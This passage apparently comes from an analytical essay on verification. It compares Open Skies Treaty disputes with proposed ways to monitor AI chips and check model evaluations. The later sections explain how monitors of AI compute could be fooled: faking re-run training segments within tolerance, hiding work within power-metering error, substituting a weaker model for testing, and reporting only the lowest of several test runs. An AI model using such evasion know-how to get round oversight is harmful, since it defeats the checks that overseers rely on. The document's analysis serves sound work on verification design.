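Real coverage would be lower, because strips overlap and turns use up distance. With a 20-kilometre strip, the Romanian-American route was about as long as it needed to be to cover the region, while the cap would have left a third of it unseen. The Russian ministry estimates that a 500-kilometre flight covers 77 to 98 per cent of the region, assuming the widest possible strip. For the area used here, that implies a strip about 23 to 29 kilometres wide. A crew that has to fly lower to get under cloud will cover a narrower strip.

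So even by Russian figures, one flight could not photograph all of Kaliningrad. Russia answers that the commission's decision concerns Russia as a whole, and that crews allowed 5,500 kilometres in total need no more flights than before to see all of it. That arithmetic may be right, but it does little for the Baltic states. Each flew about one mission a year over the nearest Russian military district, and had little reason to use part of that flight on Siberia. The ban on reducing an airfield's maximum flight distance is harder for Russia to answer. The American reading of the rules seems better, and the State Department said that most parties agreed with it.

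In February 2020 Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian mission fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, 5 kilometres more than its limit. With a photographed strip 20 kilometres wide, the extra distance added 100 square kilometres of coverage.

### The Georgian border and the lost season

After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Since neither had joined Open Skies, Russia argued that observation aircraft had to stay ten kilometres from its border with them. In May 2010 it rejected a joint American-Romanian flight on these grounds, and Frear (2017) describes such refusals as consistent policy from then on.

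The United States replied that both regions belong to Georgia, a party to the treaty, so the ten-kilometre rule did not apply. Every other party also regarded them as Georgian. Russia answered that the closed strip made up only 0.02 per cent of its territory and that suitable cameras could photograph it from outside. That reduces the practical harm but doesn't address the legal objection.

Georgia's response was much broader. In April 2012 it told the consultative commission that it would no longer admit any flight with Russian participation and would stop flying over Russia. Until the year before, Russia and Britain had made one joint flight over Georgia each year. Georgia blamed the Russian restrictions near Abkhazia, but Spitzer points out that the treaty has no provision for suspending obligations towards just one other party. On the treaty's text alone, Georgia's ban is at least as hard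 to defend as Russia's restricted strip.

For several years this affected only a few flights. But the parties adopted each year's distribution of flights as a single package, by consensus. In October 2017 Russia again requested a flight over Georgia, and Georgia refused to accept any package that included one. So from 1 January 2018 nobody flew observation missions, and crews kept in practice with training flights.

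The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) instead attributes the interruption to the United States blocking Russia's use of new digital cameras. The dates don't fit this explanation, because flights had already been stopped for eight months when the parties examined the new Russian aircraft and cameras in September 2018, and about a week later Washington announced that it would approve them. Spitzer's account of the quota dispute, which Davis shares, is more convincing.

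Under the treaty, if the parties cannot agree within three weeks on the flights for a particular state, the previous year's distribution for that state stays in force. It is unclear why this rule did not allow the season's flights to go ahead despite the deadlock. One possible reason is that Russia had already failed to get a flight over Georgia in 2016 and 2017, so another year of the old distribution would have given Georgia what it wanted.

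In April 2018 Russia lifted its restriction along the border, but warned that this would last only if Georgia admitted Russian flights, which Georgia did not do. The deadlock ended on 22 October, when the parties agreed on flights for 2019 after Russia dropped its request. Flights resumed over the rest of the treaty area, but the original dispute remained unsettled, and in April 2019 Russia again kept a mission out of the border strip, one flown by Sweden, Germany and the United States.

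Territorial disputes could also keep flights out of land that a government wanted to open. In May 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia offered to let missions over Russia include the peninsula. The other parties declined because none of them recognised Crimea as Russian. Spitzer suggests a "status-neutral" arrangement for the Georgian dispute, which would let flights go ahead without affecting anyone's position on who owns the land. Such a clause would have been much easier to agree in 1992 than after a war.

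### The refused flight of 2019

In September 2019 an American-Canadian mission planned to fly over Tsentr 2019, a large Russian military exercise. Russia approved the two-segment plan. On 20 September its air traffic controllers barred the second segment, over the Orenburg area, because they could not guarantee safety with so many aircraft and air defence units active. Russia offered a later date and extra time, but the United States and Canada declined.

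In a June 2020 report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department argues that the treaty opens hazardous airspace to observation. A host may suppress the dangerous activity or propose another height, route or time while the two sides discuss the flight plan, but Russia had already signed it. Russia's offer would also have moved the flight outside the 96-hour window to a few days later, when the exercise in that area was over, so the photographs would have missed what the flight was meant to observe. Russia may have been sincere about safety, and it says that other parties have used the same argument against Russian flights. But it knew about the exercise when it approved the route, and the treaty text clearly favours the American side.

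Some restrictions did not last. From 2002 Russia kept observation aircraft above 5,100 metres over Chechnya, citing the conflict there. Most American cameras had to be flown lower to capture the finest detail the treaty allowed, so the limit made their pictures coarser. It was still in force in 2015, but *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that by 2020 four Democratic senators cited it as a problem that diplomacy had solved. In 2015 Russia also demanded advance payment for any flight that Ukraine made alone. Ukraine refused to pay, and worked around the demand the next year by asking to fly over Russia only with partners.

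### Finding the chips

An aircraft over a data centre can photograph its roof, cooling equipment and power lines, but not the chips inside. An agreement on AI would therefore need ways to locate chips as well as a right to visit the sites that hold them.

Satellites can find the largest sites. A site with 100,000 chips like the H200 needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. But 5,000 such chips need 3.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, and the building that holds them can look like a warehouse.

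Electricity records would narrow the search, because a busy cluster draws a lot of power day and night and most factories don't. Aluminium smelters and some other plants do, so high, constant use would justify only a question and perhaps a visit. But the host's grid operators hold the records, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them.

Supply-chain records approach the problem from the other end. A treaty could require the few makers of advanced AI chips to register each chip's serial number, and owners to report every later sale, move or disposal. Inspectors could then work out how many chips a country should have:

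chips made at home + imports − exports − chips scrapped

If a register of serial numbers lists 1,000,000 chips in a country and the declared sites hold 940,000, the government has to explain the other 60,000. At the speed assumed earlier for a training run, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days. The CFE Treaty used serial numbers in a similar way when states destroyed weapons. Each destruction site kept a register, and inspectors could record the numbers before the work began and check them afterwards. Starting a chip register would be the hardest part, since it would have to cover millions of chips that companies had already sold, some of them through smugglers.

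Inspectors would visit sites to check the register against the chips actually there. Suppose a site lists 50,000 chips, but the host has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. They can do this in a short visit, so a time limit would hinder inspectors less than the distance limit did over Kaliningrad. A host that chose which racks to show could conceal the removal, so the treaty should let the inspectors choose.

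An undeclared site would call for a challenge inspection. Short-notice visits on the CFE timetable could show how many chips a site has, because eleven hours is too short to empty a building of 50,000 chips, which at eight to a server means moving more than 6,000 heavy machines. But an operator could stop a training run, copy the model elsewhere and wipe the disks in that time, so inspectors would need records made while the chips ran to learn what they had been doing.

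### Military sites

Governments will want to keep inspectors out of data centres that serve intelligence agencies or nuclear forces. Open Skies did not exempt such sites, but it only allowed them to be photographed from the air. No government will offer the same access to the inside of a military computing centre. The CFE treaty let states refuse challenge inspections, which was tolerable because one refusal could hide only a limited number of tanks, and the tanks had to leave the site to be useful. But a computing cluster can be used without ever leaving its building, and the finished model can be sent out over a cable.

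An agreement could instead cap the number of chips at exempt sites. The right cap depends on the threshold for training runs. At the speed assumed earlier, 50,000 exempt chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly 16 times a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The same chips would need about 19 months to reach a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. An exemption of this size would therefore make the lower threshold almost meaningless but leave the higher one with some force. Inspectors could count the chips entering an exempt site without learning what the military did with them.

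Commercial sites with military customers are a harder case. Armed forces rent computing from the same companies as everyone else, so a government could put a small defence project in a huge data centre and declare the whole site off limits. To prevent this, an agreement would have to limit the exemption to particular rooms or racks and keep the rest of the site open to inspection, much as a declared CFE site included all the ground within its boundary.

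### Data centres abroad

The Georgian dispute arose because the right to fly depended on whose territory lay across a border. Computing raises similar questions even without a war. An American company might run a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company. Malaysia would control access to the building, the United States could regulate the operator, and the Chinese company would own the model. A treaty between only the United States and China would not oblige Malaysia to admit inspectors.

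The CFE Treaty had a rule for buildings that one party used on another's territory. The host told the user about the inspection request, and the user then exercised the rights and duties of an inspected state in cooperation with the host. The same rule would work for cloud computing as long as both states had joined the agreement. For hosts outside it, each party could make its own companies responsible for access by forbidding them to run or rent large clusters in any country that kept inspectors out. A site in Malaysia used by both American and Chinese companies would then count towards both countries' declarations, so the treaty would need a rule against counting its chips twice.

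Taiwan would be a much harder case. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a chip register would be badly incomplete without its factories. China regards the island as part of its territory. If China listed Taiwanese factories among its own declared sites, much as Russia offered flights over Crimea, the United States would almost certainly refuse to inspect them on those terms. If the United States arranged access directly with Taiwan's government, China could object that this treated Taiwan as a state. The drafters could identify sites by company and coordinates, without naming a country, and add a clause that no visit affects any claim to territory. They would need to settle this before the first inspection and keep it out of any annual decision on quotas, where one objection could stop inspections everywhere.

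## Approving the instruments and limiting what they reveal

Observers with a right of access still need instruments that can detect what the agreement is meant to reveal. But a camera powerful enough to do that also records collateral information, meaning the host's secrets that have no bearing on compliance. Open Skies therefore limited what its sensors could record and let every party test them. Monitoring AI chips poses the same problem, but the instruments are much harder to test.

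### The Open Skies sensor rules

Article IV of the treaty allows four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which an observer can tell them apart, so a lower figure means a sharper picture. The last column below shows how many of these distances fit along a seven-metre tank.

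| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Steps along a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | 23 |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | 23 |
| Infrared scanners, which record heat | 50 cm | 14 |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | 2 |

With 23 steps, an analyst can usually tell a tank from a lorry. The tank is little more than a blob on the radar image, but radar works at night and through cloud.

A camera resolves finer detail the lower it flies, so the treaty enforced its 30-centimetre limit on resolution by setting a minimum altitude for each camera. A camera that resolved 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres would resolve 15 from 1,500, so the crew could not use it below 3,000. Russia's 5,100-metre altitude floor over Chechnya mattered because the same camera would resolve only 51 centimetres from that height. All sensors had to be commercially available to every party, and the aircraft could not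 carry equipment for collecting other electronic signals.

Before a type of aircraft could fly missions, the other parties had a right to help test it. The treaty annex on certification, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative keeps online, allowed a week for this. Up to 40 experts, with at most four from any one country unless the parties agreed otherwise, first examined the aircraft on the ground. The certifying state then flew it over a target made of black and white bars of different widths. The experts determined the resolution from the narrowest bars that stayed distinct in the pictures, and used it to work out the lowest permitted altitude for each sensor. If the participants could not agree on a joint report, the aircraft could not fly missions until they did. States that did not take part had no right to reject the result.

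The parties tested only one aircraft of each type with a given set of sensors. After that they relied on inspections before each mission, and either side could ask the crew to fly over a calibration target again. When the observing state brought its own aircraft and the crew exposed two sets of negatives, the host chose which set to keep, so a crew that put inferior film in one camera could not know which set the host would take.

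### From film to digital cameras

The treaty named black-and-white film as the medium for still cameras, but it let the consultative commission approve other media and better sensors by consensus, without a formal amendment. The commission's experts were discussing digital images by 2007, according to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*. A review conference in 2010 accepted that states would soon have to replace their film cameras. The US Air Force found its own film cameras nearly obsolete and increasingly expensive to maintain.

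Russia was the first to move to digital sensors. By early 2016 it had used them on shorter flights over Europe for about a year, with American and European approval, as the Anchorage Daily News (2016) reported. On 22 February it submitted technical data for a Tupolev Tu-154 that it wanted to fly over the United States with a digital camera. The submission opened a review of at least 120 days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon official decries Russian flights over US* (2016).

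Senior American officers objected in public. Admiral Cecil Haney, who led the command responsible for US nuclear forces, wrote to a congressman that Russian flights could photograph "national critical infrastructure" as well as military bases. He added that the cost of reducing this vulnerability was increasingly hard to estimate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia requests spy flight over U.S.* (2016) quotes the letter. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that digital techniques gave Russia a significant advantage in mapping infrastructure, bases and ports.

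Stewart's concerns went beyond the new camera. He had called the treaty "designed for a different era" in February 2015, a year before the Russian request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015). Inside Defense reported that Haney "remained unflappable" when members of Congress asked him about the request. The US military was putting the same type of sensor on many of its own aircraft.

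Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, replied that the United States received a copy of every photograph and so knew exactly what Russia had seen. It also knew each route in advance and could warn sensitive sites, which could then cover things up. Her reply addresses the worry about secret weapons better than it addresses Haney's, because ports and power stations are too large to cover, and Russia still had its photographs of them even if the United States had copies.

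Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the US Navy's nuclear missile programmes, gave a better answer when he told Congress that the images were about as sharp as commercial satellite pictures and added little to Russia's other intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial images were available at 25 centimetres, a finer resolution than the treaty allowed. Refusing the flight would protect very little if Russia could buy a sharper picture of the same port.

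General Robin Rand of the US Air Force made a more technical objection, which the Federation of American Scientists presents alongside Benedict's view. He argued that Russia could keep the raw digital data and later use software to sharpen it beyond the treaty's limit. Certification cannot prevent this because it tests only the camera. But the United States was entitled to a copy of the same data and could run such software itself to find out how much more detail it revealed.

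According to Brookings, officials at the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that the switch from film to digital sensors introduced no new capabilities. That seems slightly too strong, because a cap on resolution doesn't limit the number of pictures or the colours in them. Rand pointed out that a digital system could collect many more images, and the Stimson Center describes a sensor that recorded red, green, blue and near-infrared light, whereas the treaty's film recorded black and white. Still, the parties had expected this change for years and had agreed to it.

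### The refusal of September 2018

Russia next presented a newer aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-214ON. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, 72 experts from 23 states examined it at Kubinka from 2 to 11 September 2018. The head of the American delegation then refused to sign the report, citing instructions from Washington. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) also notes that the United States gave no explanation.

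The United States reversed its refusal on 18 September, according to Defense News' *US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft* (2018). A State Department official said the approval followed an extensive review with experts from allied countries. An American representative signed the approval on 24 September, TASS reported, and Russia could then use all three of its aircraft types abroad. The refusal had lasted about two weeks and probably prevented no Russian missions, because the Georgian dispute had already stopped them for the year.

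The episode still exposed a gap in the certification rules. A state that blocked another state's aircraft did not have to explain why, even though a state that called off its own observation flight had to send every other party a written explanation within seven days. Russia ultimately got little use out of its approval. After Russia decided to leave the treaty, the state conglomerate Rostec announced that it would refit both Tu-214ONs for other work, according to Janes' *Russia to retrofit and rerole Open Skies aircraft*.

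### Old aircraft and better satellites

The United States flew two OC-135Bs, which the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty* describes as modified Boeing 707s. The Air Force had planned to have digital cameras fully working on them by late 2019. Davis cites a press report that described the fleet as "one tired old jet" by April 2020. The government had budgeted for two new aircraft, but the Air Force cancelled them that July, after the United States had given notice that it would leave the treaty.

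Some critics thought the aircraft were not worth replacing. American spy satellites already photographed Russia in more detail than the treaty allowed, so these critics believed the flights mainly helped Moscow. Davis accepts that satellite pictures are often as good or better, but points out that satellites follow fixed orbits and cannot photograph through cloud. An aircraft can fly under the cloud, at a time its crew chooses.

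Brookings quotes a 2012 statement by the former US secretary of state George Shultz and others that the flights were the "only means" for countries without sophisticated satellites to get timely overhead pictures. Commercial imagery has weakened this argument, since Estonia can now buy a photograph of a Russian base. But a buyer depends on the seller, and the Russian government can call the photograph a fake. It would find it harder to dismiss a picture from an Open Skies flight, because its own experts had tested the camera, its officials were on board, and it holds a copy. A smaller state trying to persuade its allies that something is wrong may care more about having a picture that is hard to dispute than about a few centimetres of resolution.

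### Why proof of compliance exposes weakness

The American complaints about Open Skies are an instance of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on arms when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. Their answer runs as follows:

1. Arming is costly, so two rivals would both gain from a deal that spared them the expense.
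2. A state will keep the deal only if its rival is likely enough to catch and punish cheating.
3. When satellites and spies cannot catch cheating reliably, the rival needs access that the state itself grants.
4. This access also reveals things that would help the rival in a war or an arms race.
5. If it reveals too much, the rival does better by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses access.

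A deal therefore needs enough access to satisfy the second premise but not so much that it creates the problem described in the fifth, and for some weapons no level of access meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman put this in a mathematical model, and made-up numbers help to show how it works. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 10 over time. A conflict would waste 2, leaving the inspecting state with 5 and the inspected state with 3. If the inspected state secretly acquired a new weapon, its payoff would rise to 8. Each attempt costs 0.1 and has a 30 per cent chance of success, and both states value the next round at 90 per cent of the present one. As long as the inspectors learn nothing else of use, the inspected state will keep the deal if:

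0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × detection rate) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 3) − 0.1

The left side is its expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. The deal holds if inspectors catch at least 56 per cent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

The other condition limits what the inspectors may learn. The inspected state could throw them out and arm openly, which is worth 3.95 with these numbers. The inspecting state could wait one round and then attack or build up its own forces, using what it had learned. Let W be its payoff from doing so. No division of the benefits keeps both states in the deal unless:

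1 + 0.9 × W + 3.95 ≤ 10

The 1 is the value of the current round. W can therefore rise from 5 to about 5.6. Above that, no deal is possible, no matter how well inspections detect cheating.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept in them, and the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996, and the United States took this as a sign of guilt.

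The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, shows one way to limit what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later designed a sensor for the exit of a missile plant. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

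Coe and Vaynman concede that leaders' judgment of the danger is what counts. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Haney and Benedict gave Congress quite different estimates of what the same Russian flights revealed. So an official who warns of leaks may be right, but the warning alone is weak evidence that a deal is too dangerous.

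### Technologies that resist inspection

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later studied which technologies make this trade-off worst. They look at how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also look at how deeply a technology is built into the armed forces and the wider economy, which determines what else inspectors will see.

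Daley uses two of their examples, a missile silo and a fermenter. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks like nothing else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Tanks fall in between. They are easy to identify, but an army base holds plenty besides tanks, which helps explain why the CFE negotiators restricted where inspectors could go and for how long.

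Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to combine the worst of both properties and doubt that states can agree to control it. Daley is less pessimistic about computing hardware. A large cluster of chips is a visible industrial plant, even though customers, researchers and spies may all use it in the same week. An inspector can count the chips fairly easily, as with tanks at a depot. Finding out what they are computing is harder, like finding out what a fermenter is being used to make.

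### How chip monitoring would work

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for large-scale AI computing. If the layers were fully implemented, each could detect violations on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
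| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips or servers | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings | Too imprecise to catch small violations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, interception and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

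In the earlier example of a run on 10,000 chips for 90 days (3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP), the operator first declares the model, code and data, along with copies of the partly trained model saved during the run. To keep these secret, it can give the inspectors only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number calculated from the contents. If anyone alters a file, its fingerprint no longer matches.

The chips then keep signed records. When a chip starts up, a feature called secure boot checks that it is running approved system software. This software logs which code, data and model the chip uses, and signs the log with a secret key inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has edited the log. Such records are the most direct form of attestation, but they come from the inspected state's own chips, so Baker and colleagues add devices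 outside the chips.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data that servers exchange. Chips training one model together have to share their results constantly, so inspectors can compare the sample with the traffic that the declared run should produce. A tap between server racks captures less than one between individual chips. Inspectors can't use encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

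Next, inspectors re-run parts of the work. Suppose they divide the run into 10,000 segments and pick 60 at random. For each one, they load the model saved at the start, repeat the computation and see whether they arrive at the model saved at the end. If the operator faked 5 per cent of the segments, the chance of picking at least one fake is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The check repeats only 0.6 per cent of the computation, which 500 similar chips could do in 11 days. But results on different machines rarely match exactly, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and an operator might construct fakes that differ by no more than that. Baker and colleagues say catching these would take further tests.

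Re-running shows that the declared work is real but cannot show that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors can meter the site's power use and compare the total with what the declared work should have consumed. If the comparison is accurate to within 5 per cent, the margin at the 10,000-chip site could hide the work of 500 chips, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. At a 100,000-chip site it could hide 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for an entire run above a threshold of 10²⁵. With a threshold of 10²⁷, an error of this size would hardly matter.

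### Who would build and certify the devices

For devices outside the chips, Baker and colleagues recommend one simple, open design for all parties, which the governments might develop together. The inspected state would scan the devices for hidden parts, take apart a random sample and control what the devices could transmit. The re-runs would take place on a separate "trusted cluster". The inspecting state would supply and guard the cluster's machines, while the inspected state would guard the building and check everything that left it.

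This resembles Open Skies certification, in which potential rivals inspected the same aircraft with their own measuring equipment. But a monitoring chip is harder to check than a camera, whose most important ability, resolution, can be measured with a striped target. The chip could pass every test and still contain a hidden function that stays inactive until someone sends the right signal. Open Skies experts could also examine one aircraft and accept others of the same type, whereas accurate monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in all.

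Security features inside AI chips are harder still to certify, because the chips are already designed and built. American inspectors would have to trust signatures from Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust those from Nvidia's, though either company could in theory build in a way to forge records. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing scans of finished chips with their designs, which chipmakers guard closely.

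### What the records would leak

Limiting how much data leaves the trusted cluster can protect a model well. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up about 1.1 × 10¹² bits in a common format. If the inspectors receive only a yes or no from each test and run 1,000 tests a day, they would need about three million years to copy that many bits.

Other secrets are much smaller, such as the start date of a training run, which fits in a few bytes and may be what a rival wants to know. Daley warns that even summary records can show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images and hiring data, they might reveal when the laboratory's next model is due. The rival can also store the records and analyse them again in five years with better software, as Rand feared Russia would do with its raw images.

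Daley therefore proposes making "filterability" a design requirement. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor did something like this for missiles. Daley cites research that has measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filtering would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

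### How much of this exists

When Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, many of the technical parts did not exist or had not faced serious attack. Several chip companies had built or announced relevant security features, but such features had a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own versions and those of its rival AMD. Some flaws are in the hardware, where software updates cannot fix them, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could start soonest, though they will detect less if AI takes over the work of the engineers who might have talked.

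Signed records also depend on cryptography, where AI is now finding weaknesses. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a signature scheme that its designers hoped would become a US standard able to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work of breaking a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a rich attacker could manage. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

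Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its failure does not mean that the signature schemes now in use are broken. But an agreement on AI might rely on the same signatures for decades. The agreement could require every record to carry signatures from two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. The parties could also exchange fingerprints of their records every day. Someone who broke a scheme years later could then forge new records but not replace the old ones.

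### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley claims that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Better analysis catches more cheating but also extracts more secrets from the same data, so the inspected state hands over less. The inspecting state is then less certain of compliance and asks for more data.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how this could happen. In the example above, suppose that what inspectors learn shifts 0.4 from the inspected state to the inspecting state in any conflict. The inspecting state now has a better alternative to the deal, so it will offer less for compliance, and the detection rate needed rises from 56 to 65 per cent. Inspections with a 70 per cent detection rate still satisfy both conditions. Now suppose new software raises detection to 90 per cent but doubles the shift to 0.8. W is then 5.8, above the limit of 5.6, and the deal fails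 despite the better monitoring. The deal would have survived if the software had raised detection without revealing anything more.

So Daley's effect is possible, but it depends on detection and leakage rising together, which they don't always do. A proposed freeze on nuclear arms failed in 1964, but Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making a similar deal possible a few years later, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Satellites need no permission, so neither side could respond by granting less access. The INF sensor did need permission, but it helped because it revealed less than an inspector would have.

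The digital camera dispute only partly fits Daley's account. The resolution cap stayed the same, better processing made American officers more nervous, and some of them wanted to stop the flights. But the United States approved the cameras, after its own experts had spent years helping to write the rules for testing them.

Daley's model for such work is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Negotiators later built those methods into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for a two-decade effort, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. In one exercise, a team could hide an undeclared training run on a small cluster while a second team looked for it in the monitoring records. A third team would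 get the same records and try to work out what else the cluster had been doing.

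## Checking the results of model evaluations

Chip records can show how much computation went into a model but not what the model can do, so some proposals add a rule about testing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives an example in which every AI system must pass a standard set of evaluations before anyone deploys it, even inside the company that built it.

Under such a rule, a government might declare that a new model scored below the agreed limit on a test of whether it can help design a pathogen. A rival government would want to know that the tested model is the one in use, that the developer ran the agreed test, that the reported score is accurate, and that a low score means the model poses little danger. Engineers have at least partial solutions for checking the first three, but how to establish the fourth is still largely an open scientific problem.

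### The model in use

The simplest way to cheat is to submit a weaker model for testing. If inspectors can enter the data centre, they can compare the digital fingerprint of the tested model's parameters with that of the model running there. Someone who only receives the model's replies over the internet has no such check, because many different models could have produced a good reply.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model generated a reply. The developer first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. The developer can then produce a mathematical proof that a given reply came from the committed model. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the parameters.

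*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Making the commitment, which is done once per model, took about 39 minutes. One H100 chip then proved about 110 tokens per second, and checking a request of 1,024 tokens took 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

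Proofs take so much computation that nobody will prove every reply to every customer, but inspectors could run spot checks. Suppose a developer secretly uses a different model for 10 per cent of its replies. Inspectors pick 50 past replies at random and demand a proof for each. The developer can supply proofs only for replies from the committed model, so the chance of catching at least one substitute is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could produce 50 proofs, each covering 1,024 tokens, in about eight minutes.

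FlashProve is still a prototype. Its creators proved that the protocol is sound, but they don't guarantee that the written design, the formal version and the running code all match. More fundamentally, a proof covers only the model the developer has committed to, so it can't show that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere. To check for one, inspectors would have to search the chip records for a large training run that no tested model accounts for.

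### The agreed test

The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the tester doesn't want the developer to read the test questions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a general solution in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the code and data were the right ones.

Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that its owner can't look into. A test could then work as follows:

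1. Both governments read the testing program, approve it and record its fingerprint.
2. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with its questions.
3. The processor signs a statement that it is running the approved program. Each side checks the signature before releasing its decryption key.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and lets out only the score.

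Nvidia already sells chips with a feature of this kind. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of the technique to be available soon, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state. MIRI, the research institute where both work, repeated that doubt in its 2026 *Summary*. A government that owns the chip can take its time dismantling it, so the sealed test would be safer on a cluster that both sides guard.

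The agreement would also have to specify how many attempts, which tools and how much time a model gets in the test, because each affects the result. A model that solves a dangerous task in 2 per cent of its attempts will almost certainly fail and look safe if the rules allow one attempt. If they allow 100, it has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent, of succeeding at least once, and a determined criminal can try that many times.

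An agreement would also need a rule for scoring refusals, because two countries that treated them differently could get very different scores from the same model. Many developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but a model that declines may still be able to answer. MIRI notes that nothing yet stops a determined attacker who has a model's parameters from bypassing its trained behaviour. For some tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

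Today's outside tests are much looser than this. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, mainly to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A treaty test would have that purpose, so the parties couldn't simply adopt the current practice.

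### The score that reaches the other side

According to a United Nations brief (2025), the European Union, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but these reports do not replace external oversight. Even an honest developer can make mistakes in its own favour. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, without which it would probably have disagreed.

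A developer can also mislead without falsifying any scores, by repeating a test and reporting only the lowest result. Suppose the agreement treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 10 of 20 tasks, and a model has an even chance of solving each one. It will score below 10 in about 41 per cent of runs. If the developer secretly runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, the model will pass with a probability of about 93 per cent.

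The remedy is mostly procedural. The developer could register each run before it starts, and the testing program could count the runs and send every score to both governments at once. The program could also keep an encrypted copy of the model's answers for later disputes. Open Skies crews similarly sealed their film in front of both sides. Governments could introduce most of this now, although automating it would require the same sealed hardware as the test itself.

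### When the model recognises the test

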